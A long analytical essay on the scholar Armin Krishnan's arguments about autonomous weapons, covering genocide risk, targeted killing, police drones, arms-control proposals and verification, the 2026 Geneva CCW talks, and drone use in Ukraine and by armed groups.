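Müller thinks such weapons would probably reduce human suffering. Robots do not rape, do not become angry or afraid, and do not commit war crimes intentionally unless someone programs them to. They can let the enemy shoot first, and they record what they do, which would make it easier to identify war criminals. He dismisses the complaint about fairness much as Strawser does. Goliath probably thought David's sling was unfair, and in 1139 a Church council banned crossbows and archery against fellow Christians. Müller says the added risk of war goes down again once both sides have a new weapon.

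Müller admits that autonomous weapons could make wars more likely in the short run, so his conclusion depends on whether they reduce the suffering in each war enough to offset the additional wars. For example, if they reduced the suffering in an average war by 30 percent, an increase of more than about 43 percent in the number of wars would still raise total suffering (0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1). Müller gives no figures for either effect, but he expects the increase in wars to be small because remotely controlled weapons already let armies attack without risking their own soldiers.

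Müller also thinks it is an advantage that robots "follow orders more closely" than people do, which is true if the orders are lawful. But he lists obeying unlawful orders among the ways robots could make war worse. His calculation also covers only wars, not governments that turn the weapons on their own citizens, and by 2013 Krishnan had come to fear such governments most.

### The danger from governments

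In his essay for E-International Relations that year, Krishnan wrote that the main danger of military robots was the people who command them, not the machines. He had raised this worry before, when he told Dabringer that authoritarian states should not get the technology, but now he made it his main concern. He thought it was more important to have commanders with a strong sense of ethics, and laws that could restrain them, than to make robots behave ethically.

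Krishnan did not expect Western armed forces to set out to build merciless killers. They know the laws of war, and killing civilians brings bad publicity and undermines their strategy. But a government that started with good ethical safeguards in its robots might remove those safeguards in the hope of avoiding defeat, and this could lead to a massacre. A criminal government might never install safeguards, and could use the robots for repression or genocide against its own people.

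Krishnan said that a rule-based weapon cannot depart from its programmed limits, but its owners can change them. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to make autonomous weapons ethical through engineering. A government that wanted its human soldiers to commit a massacre would have to persuade or frighten them into it, and some might refuse or warn the victims. With robots, it might need only a software update and a few technicians.

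Finally, Krishnan writes that people have a natural inhibition against killing, and that only a few psychopaths and sociopaths can become highly effective killers. In his view, human soldiers would normally hesitate to commit genocide but robots would not, so future genocides could be faster and larger than any in history.

### Do ordinary people hesitate to kill?

The best-known evidence for such an inhibition comes from the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he claimed that only about 15 to 25 percent of American infantrymen in combat fired their weapons in the Second World War. Dave Grossman, a former army officer and psychology teacher, cited this figure in *On Killing* (1995) to argue that most people resist killing. But the military historian Roger Spiller checked Marshall's work in 1988 and found no sign in the surviving notebooks that Marshall had collected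 such statistics. Soldiers also hold their fire because they are afraid, cannot see a target or do not want to reveal their position. And Marshall reported that more than half of the infantry fired in Korea, so if there was an inhibition, training may have overcome much of it.

The history of genocide is harder to reconcile with Krishnan's claim. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion of about 500 men, many of them middle-aged, who were ordered to murder the Jews of Józefów in Poland in July 1942. Their commander offered to excuse the older men who felt unable to take part, and only about a dozen stepped forward at first. Others dropped out once the shooting began, but Browning estimates that at least 80 percent of the men assigned to shoot carried on. Historians disagree about how far antisemitism or pressure from comrades explains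 this, but few think the men were psychopaths. The political scientist Scott Straus estimates that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. They killed quickly, often with machetes and clubs.

Krishnan was wrong to say that only psychopaths become effective killers. But many of the killers did find the work distressing, which supports a weaker version of his claim. Some of Browning's policemen were sick or deliberately missed. After Heinrich Himmler watched a mass shooting near Minsk in 1941, the SS looked for methods that would be easier on the killers, and introduced gas vans. Human reluctance did not stop the murders, but the organisers considered it enough of an obstacle to seek a technical way to reduce it.

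The danger Krishnan describes would exist even if soldiers had no natural inhibition against killing. Genocide by hand requires tens or hundreds of thousands of participants, whom a government has to recruit and organise. Robots could allow a much smaller group to do it, including one that most of the army would not obey.

### Targeted killing

Krishnan also worried about targeted killing, a state's planned killing of a particular person. He told Dabringer that robotic weapons made it too easy for armies and intelligence services to kill individuals who might or might not be guilty of serious crimes, and that governments often call their opponents terrorists for convenience. He cited as a precedent the Phoenix Program in the Vietnam War, in which US and South Vietnamese forces tried to destroy the Viet Cong's political organisation through arrests and killings. He said 20,000 people died,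 and he feared that tiny robots or precise lasers would let states carry out such campaigns in secret.

He added a strategic argument in a chapter of *Hitting the Target* (2013), published by the London defence institute RUSI. The Obama administration had by then carried out more than 312 drone strikes in Pakistan, compared with 52 under George W. Bush, but only about 2 percent of strikes there were aimed at important leaders. Israel and the United States had attacked the leaders of Hamas, the Taliban and al-Qaeda for more than ten years, but none of the three groups had collapsed or made peace. They adapted, and used dead leaders as martyrs to attract recruits.

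Krishnan acknowledges contrary evidence from Bryan Price, who found that terrorist groups are especially vulnerable to losing their leaders, and Patrick Johnston, who found that campaigns against insurgents succeed more often when leaders are killed or captured. He allows that targeted killing can work against small, young or highly centralised groups. The Angolan rebel movement UNITA, for example, quickly fell apart after its leader Jonas Savimbi was killed in 2002. Krishnan's three cases are a poor test of the general question, because a group that collapses quickly would never face ten years of attacks. They do support his narrower conclusion that killing leaders cannot replace a political settlement with a large movement. The Taliban's return to power in 2021 fits that conclusion well.

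Defense Priorities' *Reevaluating US targeted killing policy* (2024) similarly finds that strikes may interrupt a group's operations but are unlikely to end them. It reports that there may be three times as many Islamic terrorist groups as before the September 2001 attacks, though this does not prove that the strikes created them. Other states may also be copying targeted killing. RUSI's *Assassinations and the Erosion of the Rules-Based Order* warns of a false belief that a rising power needs to be able to assassinate people abroad.

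Krishnan softened his position on targeted killing. In 2010 he said the West should stop using it against terrorism, but three years later he would allow it outside war zones if it was very likely to make a strategic difference. That test leaves out his earlier moral worry, since a killing can be strategically useful even if the victim was innocent or could have been arrested.

### Police drones and altered soldiers

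Krishnan (2015), in *Mass Surveillance, Drones, and Unconventional Warfare*, examined the systems that find people before anyone attacks them. US forces had collected fingerprints, eye scans and other biometric data from three million Iraqis. The Gorgon Stare surveillance system used 368 cameras to watch more than 100 square kilometres at once, and stored the images for 30 days. Krishnan expected Western governments to use such methods at home. He thought mass surveillance was useless for finding a few terrorists but could be very effective for identifying people who might join a resistance movement.

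Krishnan warned that armed police drones would weaken two restraints on violence, even if they carried only tear gas or Tasers. The drones would put officers farther from the people they were using force against, and software could decide when to use force. Police might also use "nonlethal" weapons more often because they thought the weapons were harmless. At the time, he knew of only one police force with such a drone, an Indian force whose drone could spray pepper at crowds.

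His warning about police drones is more convincing than the larger theory around it. Krishnan claims that the ultimate goal of global surveillance is to suppress resistance to globalisation. He shows that governments were building powerful systems and planning for unrest, but not that they shared this goal. By the time of this article, he had also moved far from his first objection. He now thought it absurd to call any weapon inherently humane or inhumane, because everything depended on how it was used.

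Krishnan also worried about changing the soldiers themselves. In an October 2013 article, republished in Robohub's *Robots, soldiers and cyborgs* (2014), he wrote that such changes raised "even more troubling ethical issues" than autonomous robots. He described research on electrical brain stimulation to improve concentration, and a monkey that moved a robotic arm through a chip in its brain. He asked whether an army that had spent millions of dollars on one soldier's body and mind would ever let that soldier leave, and how a democratic society could give superhuman abilities to a few of its members. He published a book on military neuroscience in 2016.

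Those questions alone hardly make enhanced soldiers worse than a robot massacre. Krishnan gives a better reason in his essay for E-International Relations, where he remarks that brain implants could make soldiers "compliant to any order". This was speculation, and the military equipment he described in 2013 was still too heavy and short of power. But if implants could ever do this, human soldiers would be as unable to refuse orders as robots, and keeping them would no longer protect anyone from a criminal government.

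## How would Krishnan regulate autonomous weapons, and have events borne him out?

Krishnan feared what governments might do with autonomous weapons but expected them to refuse any treaty that took the weapons away. He designed his proposals to work around that refusal. Most come from *Killer Robots* and his 2010 interview with Dabringer. In his 2013 essay for E-International Relations, he called more briefly for international limits, especially on offensive weapons and on uses outside war zones, such as policing.

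### Why he expected a ban to fail

Krishnan told Dabringer that the first reflex to a new kind of weapon is to outlaw it. Many scientists and philosophers wanted to abolish nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, but the countries acquiring them refused. The world came close to nuclear war several times and then learned to live with the bomb. He hoped governments could eventually cut the arsenals enough for humanity to survive a nuclear war. He expected the countries able to build autonomous weapons to refuse a ban too, because the weapons promise them too much. In the book he pointed to the United States in particular, and argued that Western restraint would not stop others.

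The later history of nuclear weapons supports his doubts about a ban. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty that prohibits them, and it came into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The negotiated limits he hoped for have been only a little more successful. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

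The comparison also has a weakness that Krishnan did not discuss with Dabringer. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make and which inspectors can trace. An autonomous weapon may need only a camera, a small computer and some software. That makes any limit on autonomous weapons harder to enforce, including a ban.

Krishnan suggested, in what he called "just speculation", that a taboo might succeed where a treaty failed. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although the weapons remain in service. Armies might likewise keep autonomous weapons to deter major powers but agree not to use them in internal wars, where less is at stake.

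A taboo works only if people can tell when someone has broken it, and autonomy is much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya's civil war had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that the panel said was programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The manufacturer replied that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. The panel did not show that a drone had selected a human target by itself, and the question remains unsettled. Libya's war was also an internal one, the kind in which Krishnan thought a taboo was most likely to develop.

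### The limits he proposed

Krishnan's most important rule would limit autonomous weapons to defensive roles in places where they are unlikely to harm civilians. *Killer Robots* adds several technical limits. An army could draw a "kill box" on the map after checking that it contained only military targets, and the weapon could attack only inside it. Its range and firepower should be small. A safety switch should disable it after a set time, or if it permanently lost contact. He also wanted to forbid self-learning software, because he feared that robots built to fight other robots would become steadily less predictable.

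The kill box is safe only as long as it stays clear of civilians. If refugees walk into it an hour after it was checked, somebody has to notice and stop the weapon. But an army that has a person watch the box constantly gives up much of what it wanted from autonomy.

Krishnan would allow some offensive uncrewed weapons but cap how many each major power could have. The cap would cover Predators and cruise missiles whether or not they were already autonomous, since they might become so fairly soon. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set a precedent by capping tanks and combat aircraft, which it defined without regard to whether anyone was on board. Russia left that treaty in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended their part in it.

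Krishnan's proposed ceiling is more demanding than it looks. In 2010 it would have limited the Predators that the United States relied on every day, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would have ruled out only a future option, since the country had no comparable autonomous weapon. Krishnan never explains why a government that refused the ban would accept the ceiling.

He also wanted to keep the technology from authoritarian governments, terrorists and private military companies. His model was the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among what are now 35 exporting countries to restrict sales of missiles and large drones. He thought the regime covered cruise missiles badly, since more than 25 countries could already build them, and proposed a separate "military robotics control regime".

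Manish (2022) asks whether the spread of drones challenges the existing regimes. One of these, the Missile Technology Control Regime, clearly controls drones poorly. Its strictest rules apply to drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The Iranian Shahed, which Russia began launching at Ukraine in 2022, carries roughly a tenth of that weight. Iran is also not a member of the regime. The United States is a member, but in 2020 it loosened its reading of the rules to make large drones easier to export.

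Krishnan thought national laws would be enough to regulate commercial robots. He believed it would be relatively easy for governments to make manufacturers limit what their machines can do, so that buyers would struggle to turn them into weapons. The industry has instead partly loosened its limits. In January 2025 DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, stopped blocking its drones from restricted areas in the United States and began showing pilots a warning instead. Buyers can also avoid a manufacturer's limits. The 117 smuggled drones that Ukraine used to attack Russian bomber bases in June 2025 reportedly ran on ArduPilot, free software that began as a hobby project.

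Krishnan's last proposals were to prevent "doomsday systems" that retaliate automatically against any attack, and to keep superintelligent computers from controlling weapons. He admitted that these dangers were very hypothetical but did not think it was too soon to regulate them. Governments have since moved partly in his direction on these points. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was only a statement, with no inspections, and it did not cover conventional weapons.

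### The ban he signed

In October 2010, the same year as the interview, Krishnan signed the Berlin Statement, which asked for a ban. Twenty-one participants in an experts' workshop endorsed it. The statement appears alongside the *Mission Statement* (2009), the founding declaration of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), whose four founders included Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow.

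The Berlin Statement would prohibit the further development, acquisition, deployment and use of armed autonomous robots. It would also limit the number, range, payload and endurance of teleoperated ones, and restrict armed machines below a minimum size. Krishnan's own demands are close to these limits but not to the ban, although the statement allows exceptions where automation "has long been customary" or where there is a compelling case for using it to protect people from immediate threats.

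Those exceptions could cover the missile defences that Krishnan wanted to keep. They fit a sentry gun less well, because the signatories thought it unacceptable for a machine to decide to use even incapacitating force against a person. Perhaps Krishnan thought a ban was worth demanding even if states would never agree to it. In his 2013 essay, he does not mention the statement and goes back to asking for limits.

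### What can an inspector see?

Krishnan's main practical argument against a ban is that compliance could not be verified. If a treaty allowed teleoperated weapons but prohibited autonomous ones, an inspector could examine a Predator for days without learning which kind it was, because a software update might make it autonomous with no visible change. The inspector would have to read the source code, and Krishnan thinks no state would show its secret military software to foreigners. Even a state that did could load a different version the next day. He told Dabringer that a treaty nobody can monitor becomes irrelevant, and gave the example of the 1972 convention on biological weapons, which had no inspections and which the Soviet Union broke on a massive scale.

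He therefore suggested counting all military robots of a certain size, autonomous or not. Inspectors can count aircraft in a hangar without knowing anything about their software, but the count does not measure what the aircraft can do. Suppose a country has 1,000 armed drones and 100 crews, each able to fly one drone at a time. It can attack with 100 drones at once. If an update lets the drones fly and choose targets without crews, the country can attack with all 1,000, but the inspectors' count will be the same. Krishnan knew that the shortage of operators was limiting the number of military robots in 2010, so he did not consider the ceilings urgent.

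Networks make the count even less informative. JAPCC's *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems* notes that an uncrewed weapon's military value increasingly depends on its control software and the outside infrastructure it works with. Krishnan addressed the same theme in a 2011 article, "UVs, Network-centric Operations, and the Challenge for Arms Control".

States would also have to agree on what counts as a military robot. Krishnan saw that a broad definition would include cruise missiles, which no major power wants to limit, while a narrow one would encourage states to build weapons just outside it. He considered separate treaties for aircraft, land vehicles and so on, but thought they would take even longer to negotiate.

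Peter Asaro, another of ICRAC's founders, suggested at the Berlin workshop that investigators could check after an attack instead. States would record the sensor and control data around every attack and show the records to the International Committee of the Red Cross. That might work for a Predator, which transmits video throughout its flight. A small drone that loses its radio link and blows itself up leaves much less to examine, and the state under suspicion would hold any records.

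Krishnan's objection to a ban also applies to most of his own proposals for weapons already in an army's hands. If inspectors cannot tell whether a drone is autonomous, they also cannot tell whether its software learns, whether it will stay inside a kill box or whether its safety switch works. Only the numerical ceilings and a rule about fixed guns, which an inspector can recognize by sight, avoid this problem. The other proposals depend on trust as much as a ban would.

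### The case for a ban

Human Rights Watch (2016) called for a legally binding prohibition and answered 16 objections to it. It argues that states give up a weapon more easily before they have spent heavily on it, and that a clear prohibition stigmatises the weapon, which can influence even governments that do not sign. This case does not depend on perfect inspections. The favourite precedent, the 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, has no inspection system. States agreed to it before armies had deployed such lasers widely.

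Blinding lasers were never very useful, however, so states lost little by giving them up. Anti-personnel mines are a harder test. The 1997 treaty against them did create a stigma, and most countries joined. But in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they would leave because an invasion no longer seemed remote.

The proposed ban is also narrower than the word "ban" suggests. In *Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, Docherty (2018) supports a treaty requiring meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions, and says this is effectively the same as prohibiting weapons without it. The coalition Stop Killer Robots now asks for a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others.

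The Red Cross has proposed a similar mixture since 2021. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. For the rest, it would limit the targets, area, duration and number of attacks, allow use only where civilians are absent, and require a person who can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

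Many of these limits resemble Krishnan's, but the two plans have different priorities. Krishnan would allow a sentry gun that shoots intruders at a closed border if civilians stayed away, because it is defensive. The Red Cross would prohibit it because it attacks people. Krishnan's position is less clear on a drone that spends 20 minutes searching an empty plain for tanks. His rule about defensive roles seems to exclude a weapon that searches for targets, but he also told Dabringer that tanks crossing uninhabited land would be an ideal target for an autonomous weapon. The Red Cross could allow the drone, since it attacks only objects, for a short time, in a small area without civilians.

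The Red Cross has the better rule here, because a machine is most likely to encounter refugees at a border, and people are much harder for it to identify than tanks.

### Geneva in 2026

States negotiate on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus. The convention's group of experts has been refining a draft text since 2024. The May 2025 version would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, which is close to Krishnan's test of illegality. It would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over all others, and it listed limits on targets, time, area and scale as ways to achieve this. It did not include the Red Cross's proposed prohibition on attacking people or Krishnan's proposed ceilings on numbers.

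In October 2026 Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador, proposed that states negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons and complete a draft by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the two years. Seven countries had wanted to finish in 2027, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Midway through the CCW's review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots counted more than three quarters of the convention's 128 members in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

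That was not enough. The talks broke down over Russian objections just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s reporting. The conference then told states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that members could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The experts have two years to produce a text. Bot Mutiny reported before the conference that the United States had also sought to block binding rules.

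Krishnan predicted that the countries able to build these weapons would not give them up, and in Geneva two of the most important, Russia and the United States, resisted even binding rules. But their resistance is evidence more about those two governments than about whether a ban is possible, since most states could still write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States would probably stay out, and the treaty would then test whether stigma can influence them. Krishnan's own ceilings would need both countries to agree.

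### War between large armies

Krishnan told Dabringer in 2010 that high-intensity wars against major military powers had "fortunately become far less likely". He expected most wars to remain internal, small and low-tech. By 2013, when he wrote an article for Robohub, he thought the Pentagon would turn to robots for short, massive air campaigns against opponents with modern air defences, including China and Russia.

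Krishnan said that highly autonomous weapons would be useful mainly in high-intensity wars. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 brought back long, high-intensity war between two large armies, and his reasoning implies that such a war would create demand for these weapons. Internal wars have not stayed low-tech either, as the use of drones in Sudan and Myanmar shows.

His main rule also fits the war in Ukraine poorly. It counts a Ukrainian drone that searches occupied land for Russian tanks as offensive, because the drone seeks out its targets, even though Ukraine is defending itself. A country under invasion is unlikely to accept a rule that forbids it to search for the invader. Numerical ceilings also look impractical. Ukrainian officials said the country made more than two million drones in 2024, most of them small and cheap, and no inspector could count them before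 they were used up.

### Jamming and offensive autonomy

In 2010 Krishnan thought it would be a long time before autonomous robots could fight usefully within the law, and in 2013 he still thought the available technology was not capable of offensive roles. He expected sentry robots to prepare the way by building up a good record.

Jamming provided a quicker route to autonomy. The small attack drones that both sides use in Ukraine normally depend on a radio link to a pilot, which jamming can break. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that the hit rate of most units had fallen to between 30 and 50 percent, and that new pilots might manage only 10 percent. The official expected drones with AI guidance to hit about 80 percent of the time. Few commanders would forgo that improvement while they waited for sentry guns to establish a safety record.

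Most of this guidance is limited to the last few hundred metres. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the software steers the drone to it after the signal fails. Because a person has still chosen the target, the drone is similar to the cruise missile Krishnan discusses. Jamming has also encouraged the use of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control without any autonomy.

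But some weapons appear to have gone further. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, using a commercially available computer with an Nvidia chip. Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, and nobody has published figures on how often the V2U attacks the wrong thing. If the description is right, Krishnan was too cautious about when autonomous offensive weapons would arrive. He may still have been right that machines could not select and attack targets lawfully, because an army at war can use such weapons even if they cannot comply with the law.

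Krishnan was aware of the premise for this development. He knew that enemies had easily cut the links to the remote-controlled weapons of the Second World War, and he told Dabringer that the new satellite links worked "for the moment at least".

### Armed groups

In 2010, Krishnan called robotic terrorism "still a hypothetical threat". The idea was old. The Red Army Faction, a West German terrorist group, apparently wanted to kill the politician Franz Josef Strauss with an explosive model aircraft in 1977. But Krishnan thought terrorists would keep to familiar methods unless new ones worked much better. If they did start using robots, governments could use countermeasures such as radio jammers.

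The threat soon became real. In October 2016 a booby-trapped Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, and the group later dropped grenades from cheap commercial drones during the battle for Mosul. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones to attack the towers that carried Israel's border cameras and remotely controlled machine guns. The attack is also relevant to Krishnan's hopes for robotic border defence, since a few cheap drones helped to disable an expensive system of guns and sensors.

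Jammers help against drones that need a pilot, but are less useful against drones that fly to a preset place. Krishnan partly anticipated this when he mentioned that terrorists could build a simple GPS-guided aircraft. In July 2024 a drone launched by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, killed a man in Tel Aviv after flying more than 2,000 kilometres. Defenders can also jam satellite navigation, but jamming doesn't stop a drone from navigating with a camera that recognises the ground below.

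Krishnan's forecast still holds in one respect. The Islamic State, Hamas and the Houthis all held territory when they made these attacks, and he had already told Dabringer that a large paramilitary organisation such as Hamas could obtain drones. People chose the targets in all of these attacks. Krishnan wanted his export regime to keep terrorists from getting weapons that choose their own targets. To have such weapons now, terrorists would need little more than the software and commercial parts that armies are using in Ukraine.

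### Specialised machines

In 2013 Krishnan mentioned predictions that human-like machine intelligence could arrive by 2029 or sooner, but he thought machine intelligence would probably remain "context-specific", good at particular tasks but without a person's general ability. In his Robohub article he accepted that armies might have robots with strong AI within twenty years, but doubted that they would be useful or legal.

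The first of these forecasts is out of date, because AI is no longer limited to specific contexts. By 2026 a single language model could write software, translate between dozens of languages and work through mathematical proofs.

The largest general-purpose AI models run in data centres, so a drone that used one would need a radio link, which jamming can cut. The software on board a small attack drone is still narrow, much as Krishnan expected. For now, general-purpose models are more useful to the people who write that software, because they make it easier for a small team to turn an ordinary drone into one that finds its own targets.
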